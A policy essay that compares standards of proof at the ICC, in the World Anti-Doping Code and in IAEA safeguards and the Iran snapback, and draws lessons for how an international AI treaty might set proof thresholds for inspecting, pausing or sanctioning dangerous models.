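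Troops commanded by Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician, committed murder, rape and pillage in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. In 2016 three trial judges unanimously convicted him of failing, as commander, to take "all necessary and reasonable measures" to prevent or punish the crimes. In June 2018 the appeals judges acquitted him by three votes to two.

The majority and the dissenting judges in the International Criminal Court's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo* (2018) agreed that a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Both began by asking whether a reasonable trial chamber could have been satisfied to that standard. But the majority held that deference to the trial judges' findings "must be approached with extreme caution". Findings had to be "clear and unassailable", and the appeals judges had to overturn any that "can reasonably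 be called into doubt". The majority described this as merely applying the standard of proof.

*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Sanji Mmasenono Monageng and Judge Piotr Hofmański* (2018) argues that the conviction should have been upheld. The trial judges had heard 77 witnesses and admitted 733 items of evidence over almost four years, and the dissenters doubted that anyone could match that familiarity by reading the record. They also argued from the text of the Statute, which lets trial judges convict by majority and so allows for one reasonable judge having a doubt that the other two do not share. If a serious doubt in the mind of a reasonable person were enough to overturn a finding, hardly any split conviction would survive an appeal.

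That is a good objection to the majority's wording, which was also inconsistent. In one paragraph the majority called such a doubt "a strong indication" that the trial judges had erred. In the next it required reversal of any finding that could reasonably be called into doubt.

Article 66 could not settle the matter because it sets how sure trial judges must be, not how closely appeals judges should review their findings. The majority pointed out that the Statute does not address deference on appeal. Proof was not the only issue, because the majority also held that some of the crimes fell outside the charges and disagreed with the trial judges about what a commander in Bemba's position had to do.

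### Gbagbo and Blé Goudé: a stage without a standard

The trial of Laurent Gbagbo, a former president of Côte d'Ivoire, and his ally Charles Blé Goudé revealed a gap between the stages for which the Statute sets a standard. The Prosecutor charged them with crimes against humanity committed during the violence that followed the 2010 election, and finished presenting her evidence in January 2018. The trial judges then let the defence argue that there was "no case to answer", meaning that the evidence was too weak to require a defence. The Statute does not mention this procedure, which comes from common-law countries, and so sets no standard for it.

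The Prosecutor asked which standard applied, and Judge Cuno Tarfusser, acting for the chamber, declined to clarify. In January 2019 the judges acquitted both men by two votes to one. The written reasons, issued six months later, showed that the two majority judges described the standard differently. Judge Geoffrey Henderson asked whether a reasonable chamber could convict on the evidence so far. Tarfusser had announced the day after the acquittal that the majority had not applied the "beyond reasonable doubt" standard, but in his written reasons he said the Statute allowed no other. He added that the evidence would have failed under any standard.

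The appeals judges upheld the acquittals by three votes to two in March 2021. According to the majority in the International Criminal Court's *Judgment in the appeal of the Prosecutor against Trial Chamber I's decision* (2021), the question halfway through a trial is whether the prosecution's evidence, on its own, could prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Under a lower standard, judges might find the evidence strong enough for the trial to continue, hear nothing from the defence, and then have to acquit on the same evidence. The majority concluded that Henderson and Tarfusser had agreed in substance on how to approach the evidence, and that any doubt about their standard had not affected the result because both considered the case "exceptionally weak".

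*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Luz del Carmen Ibáñez Carranza* (2021) argued that judges could not add a stage that the treaty's parties had left out. Even if they could, she wrote, they should have taken the prosecution's evidence at its strongest and asked only whether a reasonable chamber could convict. She found that Henderson and Tarfusser had never agreed on a standard. Judge Solomy Balungi Bossa also dissented on this ground, and both dissenters would have ordered a new trial.

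The dissenters have the better argument about procedure, since the parties should have known the standard before they argued about whether the evidence met it. But the majority's point about weak evidence is hard to rebut on the outcome. A missing standard matters most in a close case, and neither Henderson nor Tarfusser thought this one was close.

### Matching the standard to the measure

An AI treaty could use the same design, and the EU AI Act already has some graduated wording. The lowest standard, a reasonable basis, would be enough to open an inspection. A whistleblower's report or a sudden jump in a model's biology scores might meet it before anyone knew what the model could do. A mistaken inspection would waste staff time and might expose some trade secrets.

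Pausing a training run would require a higher standard of proof. The inspectors might need reasonable grounds to believe, based on their own tests, that the model can give serious help with a mass-casualty weapon. Mixed results like those of the 2026 biology studies would not necessarily prevent the pause.

Lasting sanctions, such as a large fine or the loss of access to advanced chips, would require the strongest proof, because inspectors would have had time by then to gather it. The appeals judges in the Bashir case similarly explained that the ICC requires certainty only at trial, when the Prosecutor has had a chance to submit more evidence.

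The Bashir judgment also suggests how such a treaty could correct a panel that demands too much proof. If a panel refused to order a pause because the model's high scores had another reasonable explanation, the inspectors could argue that the treaty reserves that level of proof for sanctions and that the panel had made a legal error. The treaty would have to give them a right of appeal, since the 2009 refusal would have stood without one.

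Temporary measures can also last a long time. Gbagbo was in ICC custody from November 2011 to February 2019, more than seven years, and in that time no judge found more than substantial grounds to believe he was guilty. A treaty could limit the first pause to, say, 60 days and require substantial grounds to extend it. If the treaty set a standard for ordering a pause but none for extending one, the panel would face the same problem as the judges in Gbagbo's trial.

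Drafters could also learn from Bemba to specify how closely a reviewing tribunal may examine the panel's findings and which facts the standard covers. At the ICC, only the facts that make up the crime and the accused's responsibility for it need proof beyond reasonable doubt. A capability clause could likewise apply its standard to the conclusion that a model can help build a weapon, without requiring the same certainty about every test result.

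### Where the comparison fails

Criminal standards of proof protect individuals from wrongful punishment. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the expected-cost formula requires about 91% certainty before a conviction. A pause on training doesn't punish anyone, and although the developer loses time and money, it can resume if the model proves harmless.

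The Rome Statute requires stronger proof for measures that would do more harm to the accused if mistaken. It does not require less proof when a mistaken failure to act would do more harm, so convicting a suspected mass murderer takes the same standard of proof as convicting a suspected looter. This is right for a trial, but the standard for a pause should fall as the harm from missing a dangerous model rises, as the expected-cost formula implies.

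The presumption of innocence in Article 66 does not suit an AI treaty either. When the judges acquit, they must normally release the accused at once. If an AI treaty copied this rule, training would resume whenever inspectors failed to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a model was dangerous, even if they had shown that it probably was.

The highest standard is a better fit for deciding whether to penalize a developer for misconduct, such as hiding test results, which is a separate question from whether its model is dangerous.

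## The World Anti-Doping Code: a written sliding scale and a statistical margin

The World Anti-Doping Code is the common rulebook against performance-enhancing drugs in sport. It sets one standard of proof for every violation but requires hearing panels to bear in mind how serious the allegation is. The Code thus puts in writing the gravity scaling that the International Court of Justice developed in its judgments. For some drugs, laboratories also apply a numerical margin for measurement error, which is closer to what a capability test would need than anything in the Rome Statute.

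### A private code with public support

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), a private foundation under Swiss law, writes the Code. Sports bodies adopt the Code into their own rules, and athletes accept those rules when they compete. Appeals in international cases go to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), which is also private. The 2021 edition remains in force until WADA's *World Anti-Doping Code* (2026) replaces it on 1 January 2027.

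Governments support this system through UNESCO's *International Convention Against Doping in Sport* (2005). They commit to the Code's principles and agree, where appropriate, to help with testing and to withhold sports funding from suspended athletes. But under Article 4, the Code is reproduced only "for information purposes" and creates no binding obligations for them. The list of prohibited substances is an integral part of the convention, so governments have agreed by treaty which drugs to prohibit. Sports bodies still decide how sure a panel must be that an athlete broke the rules.

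Some public bodies adopt the standard. In New Zealand, the Sport Integrity Commission's *Article 3* repeats WADA's wording almost exactly, substituting the Commission for the anti-doping organisation.

An AI treaty could divide the work in the same way, by listing the dangerous capabilities itself and leaving the standard of proof to a technical code that experts can revise without another ratification. The AI code would be harder to enforce than the Anti-Doping Code, because a developer that rejects it can keep training models unless a government stops it, whereas an athlete who rejects the Anti-Doping Code cannot enter the Olympics.

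### Comfortable satisfaction

Article 3.1 of the 2027 Code places the burden of proof on the anti-doping organisation. The panel must reach "comfortable satisfaction" that a violation occurred, "bearing in mind the seriousness of the allegation". Under the article, this standard is always higher than the balance of probabilities and lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. In a comment, WADA compares it to the standard that most countries apply to professional misconduct.

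The Code's standard differs from the International Court of Justice's mainly in its upper limit. An anti-doping panel may not demand proof beyond reasonable doubt, however grave the charge, whereas Milanovic considers the Court's "fully conclusive" standard equivalent to proof beyond reasonable doubt in practice. Under the Code's lower limit, a panel may not uphold even a minor charge merely because it is more likely than not to be true.

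That still leaves panels a lot of discretion. The Code gives no percentages, but if proof beyond reasonable doubt means 95% certainty, one panel could require 55% and another 90%, and both would comply.

When the Code requires athletes to prove something, they usually face a lower standard, the balance of probabilities. For example, an athlete who has worked with a banned coach can escape a finding by showing that the contact was more likely unavoidable than not. This seems fair, since athletes rarely have an anti-doping organisation's money or investigators.

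The meaning of "bearing in mind" is less clear. In a match-fixing case that a footballer brought against UEFA, European football's governing body, a CAS panel rejected the natural reading, which is a sliding scale on which a graver allegation needs more certainty. The panel applied the same standard of comfortable satisfaction. According to the summary in Football Legal's *CAS 2018/A/5906 Kyle Cesare v. UEFA*, seriousness requires the panel to have a high degree of confidence in the quality of the evidence, but does not create "some sort of 'sliding scale'" within the standard.

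Suppose a former athlete testifies that a coach supplied drugs to a whole team, and the panel is 75% sure it is true. On a sliding scale, 75% might be enough for a minor charge but not for this one. On the CAS panel's reading, the required certainty stays the same, and the panel asks whether one person's testimony is good enough to rely on and might look for payment records or a second witness.

The two readings will often lead to the same result, because poor evidence usually makes a panel less sure, but they can lead to different ones. An expert might be 75% sure that an AI model is dangerous after either one short test or five independent tests, but a further test is much more likely to change the expert's mind in the first case. If drafters want findings that a further test is unlikely to change, they could require results from two independent teams, which is easier to check than whether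 a panel has borne seriousness in mind.

Article 3.1 also refers to the seriousness of the *allegation*, which can only raise the standard. An AI treaty would need to mention the harm from a missed halt as well, so that a graver danger could lower the standard.

Comfortable satisfaction matters most in cases that depend on witnesses and documents, such as trafficking or tampering. In a case about a positive sample, the laboratory rules settle much of the question of proof.

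### The margin for measurement error

Salbutamol is an asthma drug that athletes may inhale in limited doses. Larger doses might improve performance. A laboratory cannot observe the dose, so it measures the drug's concentration in the athlete's urine and compares it with a threshold of 1.00 microgram per millilitre (µg/ml).

No measurement is exact, and a sample just below the threshold could produce a reading just above it. WADA therefore adds a guard band and treats only readings above the resulting decision limit as findings. The method appears in WADA's *Izšķiršanas robežas apstiprinātā eksogēno sliekšņa vielu daudzuma noteikšanai ar analīzes metodēm* (2020), the Latvian translation of its 2021 technical document on decision limits:

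decision limit = threshold + guard band

guard band = 1.645 × maximum permitted uncertainty

The uncertainty is roughly the standard deviation of the readings a laboratory would get if it measured the same sample many times. If errors follow a normal distribution, 5% of readings are more than 1.645 standard deviations above the true value. A reading above the decision limit therefore shows with at least 95% confidence that the concentration exceeded the threshold.

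For salbutamol, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The maximum permitted uncertainty is 10% of the threshold, or 0.10 µg/ml.
2. The guard band is 1.645 × 0.10 = 0.1645 µg/ml.
3. The threshold plus the guard band is 1.1645 µg/ml.
4. WADA rounds this up to a decision limit of 1.20 µg/ml.

The rounding gives the athlete some extra protection. A limit of 1.20 is two standard deviations above the threshold, so a sample at 1.00 would exceed it only about 2% of the time. The laboratory also averages three measurements and drops digits after the second decimal place, so an average of 1.209 counts as 1.20 and does not exceed the limit.

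A less precise test needs a wider margin. The test for formoterol, another asthma drug, has a permitted uncertainty of 15%. The drug's threshold is 40 nanograms per millilitre and its decision limit is 50, a margin of 25%, compared with 20% for salbutamol.

The current version of the technical document dates from 2022, and German Sport University Cologne's *Decision limits for doping substances* lists it with the date 1 January 2026. LawInSport's *WADA releases four laboratory technical documents for 2022* describes a change in how laboratories report these drugs in certain combinations. The salbutamol threshold was still the same in January 2026, according to *Pharmacometric‐Based Evaluation of Salmeterol and Its Metabolite α‐Hydroxysalmeterol in Plasma and Urine*.

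The guard band clears some athletes who did exceed the threshold. If the true concentration is 1.10, the laboratory will report a violation less than one time in five. WADA partly makes up for this by using readings between 1.00 and 1.20. The laboratory reports them as negative, but recommends that the authorities take them into account when they plan future tests. An AI inspectorate could do the same with a model that scored just below its limit.

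### What the margin leaves out

The guard band covers errors in measuring salbutamol in urine, but not errors in working out the inhaled dose from that measurement, and the rule restricts the dose. People absorb and excrete salbutamol differently. A 2019 review, *Anti-doping Policy, Therapeutic Use Exemption and Medication Use in Athletes with Asthma*, cites a modelling study in which athletes who kept to the permitted dose could still exceed the decision limit. The permitted dose at the time was up to 1,600 micrograms inhaled over 24 hours, in divided doses.

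The first test is cheap and standardised. An athlete who exceeds the limit and disputes the result can ask for a slower, more direct study of how their own body processes the drug.

Most doping tests have no such margin. Sport prohibits many substances in any amount, so the laboratory only has to identify the substance. *Are doping tests in sports trustworthy?* (2022) argues that without a decision limit, nobody can assess how often such tests produce false positives or false negatives. It adds that some laboratories can detect smaller amounts than others, so the same sample might be positive in one and negative in another.

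For certain substances, WADA tells laboratories not to report estimated concentrations below a minimum reporting level. This partly addresses the problem, but it protects athletes much less than a decision limit does. Under the 2027 Code, athletes cannot challenge the minimum level or defend themselves by arguing that the laboratory's estimate was slightly too high and the true concentration was below the minimum level.

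### The presumption in favour of the laboratory

Article 3.2.2 creates a presumption that a WADA-accredited laboratory followed the required procedures. Without it, the anti-doping organisation would have to prove every step of a chemical analysis, and hearings would be very long. An athlete can rebut the presumption, and the standard of proof changes at each stage of the challenge.

| What someone must prove | Who must prove it | Standard |
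|---|---|---|
| The laboratory departed from the required procedures | The athlete | Balance of probabilities |
| The departure affected the result | The athlete | It "could reasonably have caused" the positive finding |
| The departure did not affect the result | The anti-doping organisation, once the athlete has proved the first two points | Comfortable satisfaction |

Suppose the records show that a technician ran an athlete's sample straight after a strongly positive one and skipped the required cleaning. The athlete can prove the lapse, and contamination could reasonably explain the result. The anti-doping organisation must then show that no contamination occurred, perhaps by testing the athlete's second sample. If the technician had only forgotten to sign a form, the athlete would fail at the second step, because a missing signature could not reasonably explain the result.

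This divides the burden sensibly, because the athlete has to find a specific error but does not have to prove its effect on the sample, which only the laboratory is likely to know.

Article 3.2.1 contains a separate presumption that methods and decision limits are scientifically valid if WADA approved them after consulting the relevant scientists or if they have passed peer review. An athlete who wants to challenge this must first notify WADA, which may join the case. In CAS cases, WADA can also require the panel to appoint a scientific expert. The extra steps make sense because a successful challenge to a method could affect every athlete tested with it.

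Laboratories have to earn the presumption. Under WADA's *International Standard for Laboratories* (2026), a laboratory passes through applicant, candidate and probationary stages before WADA accredits it. It must meet ISO/IEC 17025, the general international standard for testing laboratories, and take part in regular quality assessments. WADA can restrict, suspend or revoke its accreditation.

### What capability testing has and what it lacks

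The nearest counterparts to accredited laboratories are the government AI safety institutes and specialist testers such as SecureBio. They have skilled staff and have tested leading models, but no body appears to accredit them as WADA accredits laboratories. A treaty could create such a body. Once the testers had agreed on a written procedure, the treaty could also fairly easily adopt the presumption that they followed it. A developer might then show that the test questions had leaked into the model's training data, which could reasonably have raised its score. The inspectors would have to respond by testing the model on new questions.

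The presumption of scientific validity would be much harder to justify. Chemists agree on how to measure salbutamol, but biologists still disagree about whether a high score on a computer-based test shows that a model can help a novice in a laboratory. A treaty that presumed such a test was valid would settle the main scientific dispute by decree.

The lack of reference samples for AI is a bigger gap, because nobody has a model known to give novices a precise amount of help with a weapon. In anti-doping, a chemist can add a known amount of salbutamol to clean urine and ask every laboratory to measure it. WADA bases most of its maximum uncertainties on rounds in which many laboratories analyse the same material.

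Several teams could test the same model and compare their scores, which would show how much the teams differ but not whether they had all made the same mistake. A better substitute would be to train a model to have a harmless skill and conceal it, then see which teams discover it. This would measure how well testers find hidden abilities, although success with harmless skills might not carry over to weapons-related ones.

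Without reference samples, the uncertainty is also hard to estimate. The guard band formula assumes that errors are about equally likely in either direction and that their typical size is known. Capability tests have an additional error that tends to make scores too low, because weak prompts or tools can hide what a model can do. Repeating a weak test a hundred times would give very consistent scores, but all of them could be too low. A guard band calculated from the spread of those scores would be misleadingly narrow.

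Even with a reliable estimate of the uncertainty, drafters would have to decide whether to put the margin above or below the threshold. WADA puts it above because a false finding can end a career, while a missed one usually means an unfair race. If missing a dangerous model is far worse than halting a harmless one, the margin belongs below the threshold, so that a halt begins before a model's score reaches the threshold.

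A benchmark score is an uncertain measure of how much an AI system helps in a real laboratory, just as a urine concentration is an uncertain measure of the dose an athlete took. An athlete can resolve that uncertainty with a study of one person. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had too little statistical power to resolve it for AI, so a developer that disputed a benchmark result might need a larger trial.

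Procedural errors are easier to correct in AI testing than in drug testing. A urine sample is small and can degrade, but a developer can store an exact copy of a model and let any number of teams test it for years. This only helps if inspectors can confirm they have the right copy.

Stored copies also raise the question of what to do when the rules change. If WADA lowers a decision limit, laboratories may not apply the new limit to samples given before it took effect. This is fair, because the athletes could not have known about the stricter rule. An AI treaty should apply the same principle to fines for past training, but not to decisions about halting a model. If a better test shows that a model cleared last year can help build a weapon, the model is dangerous no matter when the test was introduced.

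## Nuclear safeguards and the Iran snapback: action without proof of a breach

Two nuclear texts allow serious consequences without proof that anyone cheated, whereas an anti-doping organisation has to prove its case against an athlete. Under the standard safeguards agreement, governments may act against a state if inspectors cannot confirm that all its nuclear material is in peaceful use. Under a 2015 Security Council resolution, sanctions on Iran returned in 2025 after three governments said they believed it had broken the nuclear deal.

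### Paragraph 19 and the cost of not knowing

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons use their uranium and plutonium only for peaceful purposes. Most of these states have signed a safeguards agreement based on INFCIRC/153, a model text from the early 1970s. The Agency's Board of Governors, made up of 35 governments, makes findings under these agreements.

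Under paragraph 19 of the model, the Board may act if it finds the Agency "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of uranium or plutonium to weapons. This is an inverted standard, because the Board does not have to find that any diversion took place.

Suppose a state declares 100 kilograms of enriched uranium and inspectors can find only 80. The other 20 might be in a waste tank or a weapons workshop, or might never have existed if the records are wrong. If the Agency had to prove that the uranium was in a workshop, the state could prevent a finding by refusing inspectors entry. Under paragraph 19, that refusal helps to satisfy the trigger. Uncertainty therefore counts against the state, which is reasonable because the state keeps the records and controls the buildings.

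Acting unless one is 95% sure of compliance means acting whenever the chance of a violation exceeds 5%. The expected-cost formula gives that threshold if a missed diversion does about 19 times as much harm as a needless response. Inverting the standard also gives the state a reason to produce evidence, since silence counts against it.

Paragraph 19 does not specify a required level of assurance, such as 95%. It requires the Board to consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and to give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board. According to the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the Agency's technical goal for highly enriched uranium is to detect, within a month, the diversion of roughly enough for one weapon. Inspectors can therefore show that a check is overdue without estimating the probability of a diversion.

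How easily a state can pass also depends on what the Agency has to verify. Lawyers have disputed whether it must look for undeclared material as well as account for declared material. Arms Control Law's *On the scope of IAEA safeguards in Iran* (2013) quotes a report in which the Agency claims both tasks and cites Board statements going back to 1992. The Agency also concludes there that it could not give credible assurance about undeclared material in Iran without an Additional Protocol, a further agreement that gives inspectors wider access. On that reading, the Board could make a paragraph 19 finding against many states without one. It has almost never done so, because "may" leaves the decision to the governments on the Board.

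### The other route: non-compliance

Article XII.C of the Agency's Statute, its founding treaty, requires the Board to find that non-compliance has occurred. This does not require proof of diversion either, because hiding a laboratory or refusing to answer inspectors' questions can be enough. But it does require a breach of some obligation, whereas paragraph 19 requires only that the Agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted.

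The consequences also differ. The Board must report a finding of non-compliance to all member states, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly, while paragraph 19 only permits it to make the same report. A third provision, Article III.B.4 of the *IAEA Statute* (2026), requires the Agency to notify the Security Council of questions within the Council's competence.

None of these provisions sets a standard of proof. *Diversion and non-compliance* (2022) attributes some of the debate about their meaning to differences in terminology between the documents. The provisions can also overlap, since a state that blocks inspectors may both breach its duty to cooperate and leave the Agency unable to verify. The Board has sometimes made both findings together.

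| Board finding | Basis | Votes for, against and abstaining | Report to the Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1 April 1993 | Non-compliance (XII.C) and inability to verify (Article 19 of its agreement) | 28, 2, 4 | In the same resolution |
| Iran, 24 September 2005 | Non-compliance (XII.C) and questions for the Security Council (III.B.4) | 22, 1, 12 | 4 February 2006 |
| Iran, 12 June 2025 | All three | 19, 3, 11 | 9 September 2026 |

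### North Korea: seven weeks

In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all on one occasion. Inspectors' samples suggested that it had done so several times, and the IAEA could not tell whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to visit two suspected nuclear waste sites, which might have settled the question. It made the request under its power of special inspection. *Personal Reflections*, an IAEA collection of essays, records that the agency had not previously used this power for suspected undeclared material.

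North Korea refused, calling the sites military, and in March announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the Board found that North Korea was in non-compliance and that the Agency could not verify that there had been no diversion. It reported both findings to the Security Council, only seven weeks after the request to inspect. The Board could not have acted if it had needed proof that plutonium had gone into a weapon, because the best evidence was inside the sites.

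The Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended the withdrawal and reached a deal with the United States in 1994, but it never allowed the special inspection, and it tested a nuclear device in 2006. Because the standard was low, the case reached the Council quickly, but the Council still had to decide what to do.

### Iran in 2005: old evidence, new finding

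In November 2003 the Agency's director general reported that Iran had concealed uranium enrichment and plutonium experiments for many years. The Board deplored the breaches but did not find Iran in non-compliance, a finding that would have required it to report Iran to the Security Council. Britain, France and Germany were then trying to negotiate a suspension of Iran's enrichment work.

Iran resumed converting uranium, a step before enrichment, in August 2005. The Board then found it in non-compliance, citing the breaches described in the 2003 report, which was by then 22 months old. The Board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council for four more months.

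It relied on past breaches, under Article XII.C, and on the lack of confidence that the programme was exclusively peaceful, under Article III.B.4. It did not invoke Article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement, which reproduces paragraph 19 of the model.

A lower standard of proof would have done little to speed up the finding, because the Board already had the evidence. Governments delayed the finding because of what it would trigger. An automatic consequence is meant to prevent political bargaining after a finding, but here it led governments to bargain over the finding itself.

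The Board has also treated states differently. Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of the Agency's safeguards department, asks in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* whether the Board found South Korea and Egypt in non-compliance in 2004 and 2005 and, if so, why it did not report them to the Security Council. He urges the Board to set the record straight.

### Iran in 2025: three findings in one resolution

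By 2025 the IAEA had spent years asking Iran about uranium particles at places Iran had never declared. The IAEA Board's resolution of 12 June, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), contains three separate findings.

| Paragraph | What the Board found | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly over undeclared material and activities constitute "non-compliance" | Article XII.C of the Statute |
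| 4 | The Agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of safeguarded material to nuclear explosives | Article 19 of Iran's agreement |
| 5 | The Agency's inability to give assurance that the programme is "exclusively peaceful" raises questions for the Security Council | Article III.B.4 of the Statute |

The resolution cites the director general's conclusion that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and related activities at three locations: Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The Agency could not determine whether that material had been used up, mixed with declared material or kept outside safeguards. Iran maintained that it had declared everything.

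The non-compliance finding therefore rested on Iran's failure to cooperate, and the Article 19 finding on what the Agency still did not know. If Iran had later persuaded everyone that the material was harmless, the grounds for the Article 19 finding would have weakened, but Iran's earlier failure to cooperate would have remained. A drafter can likewise separate a state's past misconduct from present uncertainty.

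Nineteen members voted for the resolution, three voted against and 11 abstained, according to UN Geneva's *Atomic watchdog says Iran not complying* (2025). AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) reports that China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against. Two of the 35 members did not vote. In paragraph 6 of the resolution, the Board postponed deciding when to report Iran to the Security Council.

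Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June. By the end of the month the Agency had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation.

*NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the sponsors' account published by the UK government, calls the report to the Security Council a "mandatory obligation" but says the Board postponed it at meetings in September and November 2025 and in March and June 2026. The Board reported Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions (Murphy, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). A duty that the Board can postpone for almost 15 months differs little from the discretion in Article 19. To make reporting automatic, an AI treaty would need to set a deadline or have the panel's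 secretariat send the report without another vote.

### When someone else causes the uncertainty

The Board repeated the Article 19 finding in June 2026, in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). By then the Agency could verify much less. Before the strikes, it had estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, enough for 10 weapons if enriched further. It has since been unable to establish how much survived.

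Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, maintains that Iran "has not been in non-compliance" and that the circumstances the Board calls violations resulted from the bombing, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). The bombing cannot explain the 2025 findings, which the Board made the day before the first strike. Iran has a fairer objection to being blamed for every gap since then, although it has also refused to let inspectors return to the bombed sites.

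Article 19 applies whatever the reason the Agency is unable to verify. That makes sense for dealing with a danger, since missing uranium is just as dangerous whether Iran hid it or lost track of it in an air raid, but it makes less sense for punishment. An AI inspectorate could face the same problem if a cyberattack destroyed a developer's training logs. The treaty could let the inspectorate pause training until it had retested the model, but require proof of fault before fining the developer.

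### Resolution 2231: a belief and 30 days

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties to the deal, known as the JCPOA, were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Security Council Resolution 2231 suspended the UN sanctions but created a procedure for bringing them back, known as the snapback:

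1. A state in the deal notifies the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance".
2. The Council must vote within 30 days on a resolution to *continue* the relief.
3. If the Council does not adopt that resolution, six earlier resolutions apply again after the thirtieth day.

Normally, Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions. Under the snapback, sanctions returned unless the Council voted to continue relief, so Britain, France or the United States could restore them by vetoing that resolution. The notifying state could stop the process by reporting within the 30 days that the issue had been resolved.

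The word "believes" sets no standard of proof for that state. The resolution does not require the state to show that its belief is reasonable and gives nobody the power to test it. The Council said it intended to consider the views of the states involved and any opinion from the deal's Advisory Board, but neither can stop the process.

Paragraph 4 of the same resolution uses a different standard, asking the IAEA's director general to report at any time if he has "reasonable grounds to believe" there is an issue of concern. In the Bashir case, the International Criminal Court's appeals judges interpreted "reasonable grounds" by comparing it with other phrases in the same treaty. The same method suggests that the Council meant to give governments more latitude than the director general, since it asked them only for a belief and did not require reasonable grounds for it.

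### The European notification

On 28 August 2025 France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) notified the Council that they believed Iran to be in significant non-performance. They said they based this on "clear factual evidence", which the resolution did not require.

The E3's *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025* (2025) took that evidence from IAEA reports. The deal limited Iran to 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67%. In May 2025 the Agency reported a stock of 8,413.3 kilograms, some of it enriched to 60%. Iran had also resumed enrichment at its Fordow plant, exceeded the limit on heavy water and stopped the inspections the deal required. It had publicly stopped carrying out parts of the deal in 2019, after the United States withdrew.

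On these facts, the E3 could probably have met a much higher standard than belief. The main dispute was whether they were entitled to use the procedure. The Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) objected the same day that the E3 had bypassed the deal's dispute resolution mechanism. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Letter dated 29 August 2025* (2025) made the same objection and argued that the E3 had forfeited the snapback by breaking their own commitments, partly by keeping sanctions they should have lifted in 2023. It concluded that the notification could not create obligations for other states.

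The E3 replied that they had started the dispute process in January 2020. They cited a statement from the deal's EU coordinator acknowledging this, and a February 2020 meeting of the Joint Commission, which oversaw the deal. Russia denied that the Commission had ever met to consider their complaint. The E3 have the better case on the documents. Paragraph 10 of Resolution 2231 only "encourages" the parties to use the dispute procedures, and paragraph 11 does not make them a condition of giving notice. But no court or neutral panel ruled on the objection.

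The United States lost a similar dispute in August 2020. It had left the deal in 2018 but argued that Resolution 2231 still entitled it to trigger the snapback. In a letter quoted in World Nuclear News' *E3 respond to 'snapback' request on Iran agreement*, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo told the Council that Iran was in significant non-performance. Most Council members, including the E3, did not accept that a state outside the deal could use its procedure. The sanctions stayed suspended, although the United States had cited much the same conduct by Iran.

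Russia's argument in 2025 resembled the European one from 2020, but the comparison is weak because the E3, unlike the United States, had never left the deal. Still, the disagreement in both years was about who may declare a belief that Iran had breached the deal, and a stricter standard of proof would not have settled that.

### Sanctions return, and only some states accept it

The E3 offered to extend the 18 October 2025 deadline for using the snapback if Iran took steps such as returning to compliance with the IAEA, but Iran did not accept. Russia and China proposed extending the deal and the resolution by six months, to 18 April 2026 (Security Council Report, *Iran*, 2025). The Council rejected that draft too, on 26 September.

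The Security Council had already voted on 19 September on whether to continue the sanctions relief, with four members in favour and nine against. A resolution needs at least nine votes in favour, so this one would have failed even if no member had a veto. The E3 later argued that the vote showed most members saw Iran's nuclear activity as a threat to international security. This overstates the result, because members voted on the relief and not on any finding about Iran. The vote does weaken the complaint that three governments imposed their belief on everyone else.

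The sanctions returned on 28 September, one month after the notification. The UN Secretariat restored the sanctions lists, and in November the IAEA's Board asked its director general to resume the reports that the old resolutions required. Those resolutions also oblige Iran to suspend enrichment.

China, Iran and Russia do not accept any of this. In a joint letter of October 2025, they declared that Resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October and that the Council's consideration of the Iranian nuclear issue had ended. Russia and Iran repeated the argument at a Council meeting in December, according to Global Issues' *Security Council remains divided over Iran nuclear programme, sanctions stay in place* (2025). At a meeting in June 2026, before the agenda was adopted, Russia accused other members of violating the Council's earlier decisions, as UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation* (2026) records.

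The dispute has weakened enforcement. The restored resolutions provide for a panel of experts to report violations, but the Council appoints the panel's members by consensus and could not agree on any for a year. The snapback prevented Russia and China from vetoing the return of the sanctions, but they could still veto the panel's mandate. On 17 September 2026 they vetoed a resolution to extend it, even though 11 Council members voted for the resolution, according to Nichols (2026), in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*.

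The IAEA's own report reached the Council that month and led to a meeting on 27 October. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic, because Russia and China can veto any new sanctions. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites on 19 November, when Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling".

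The snapback was fast, and it worked without an admission from Iran or a ruling against it. But its use left the Council's members divided over whether the sanctions legally exist, and it removed much of the remaining bargaining leverage. Iran had warned in 2015 that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop performing the deal.

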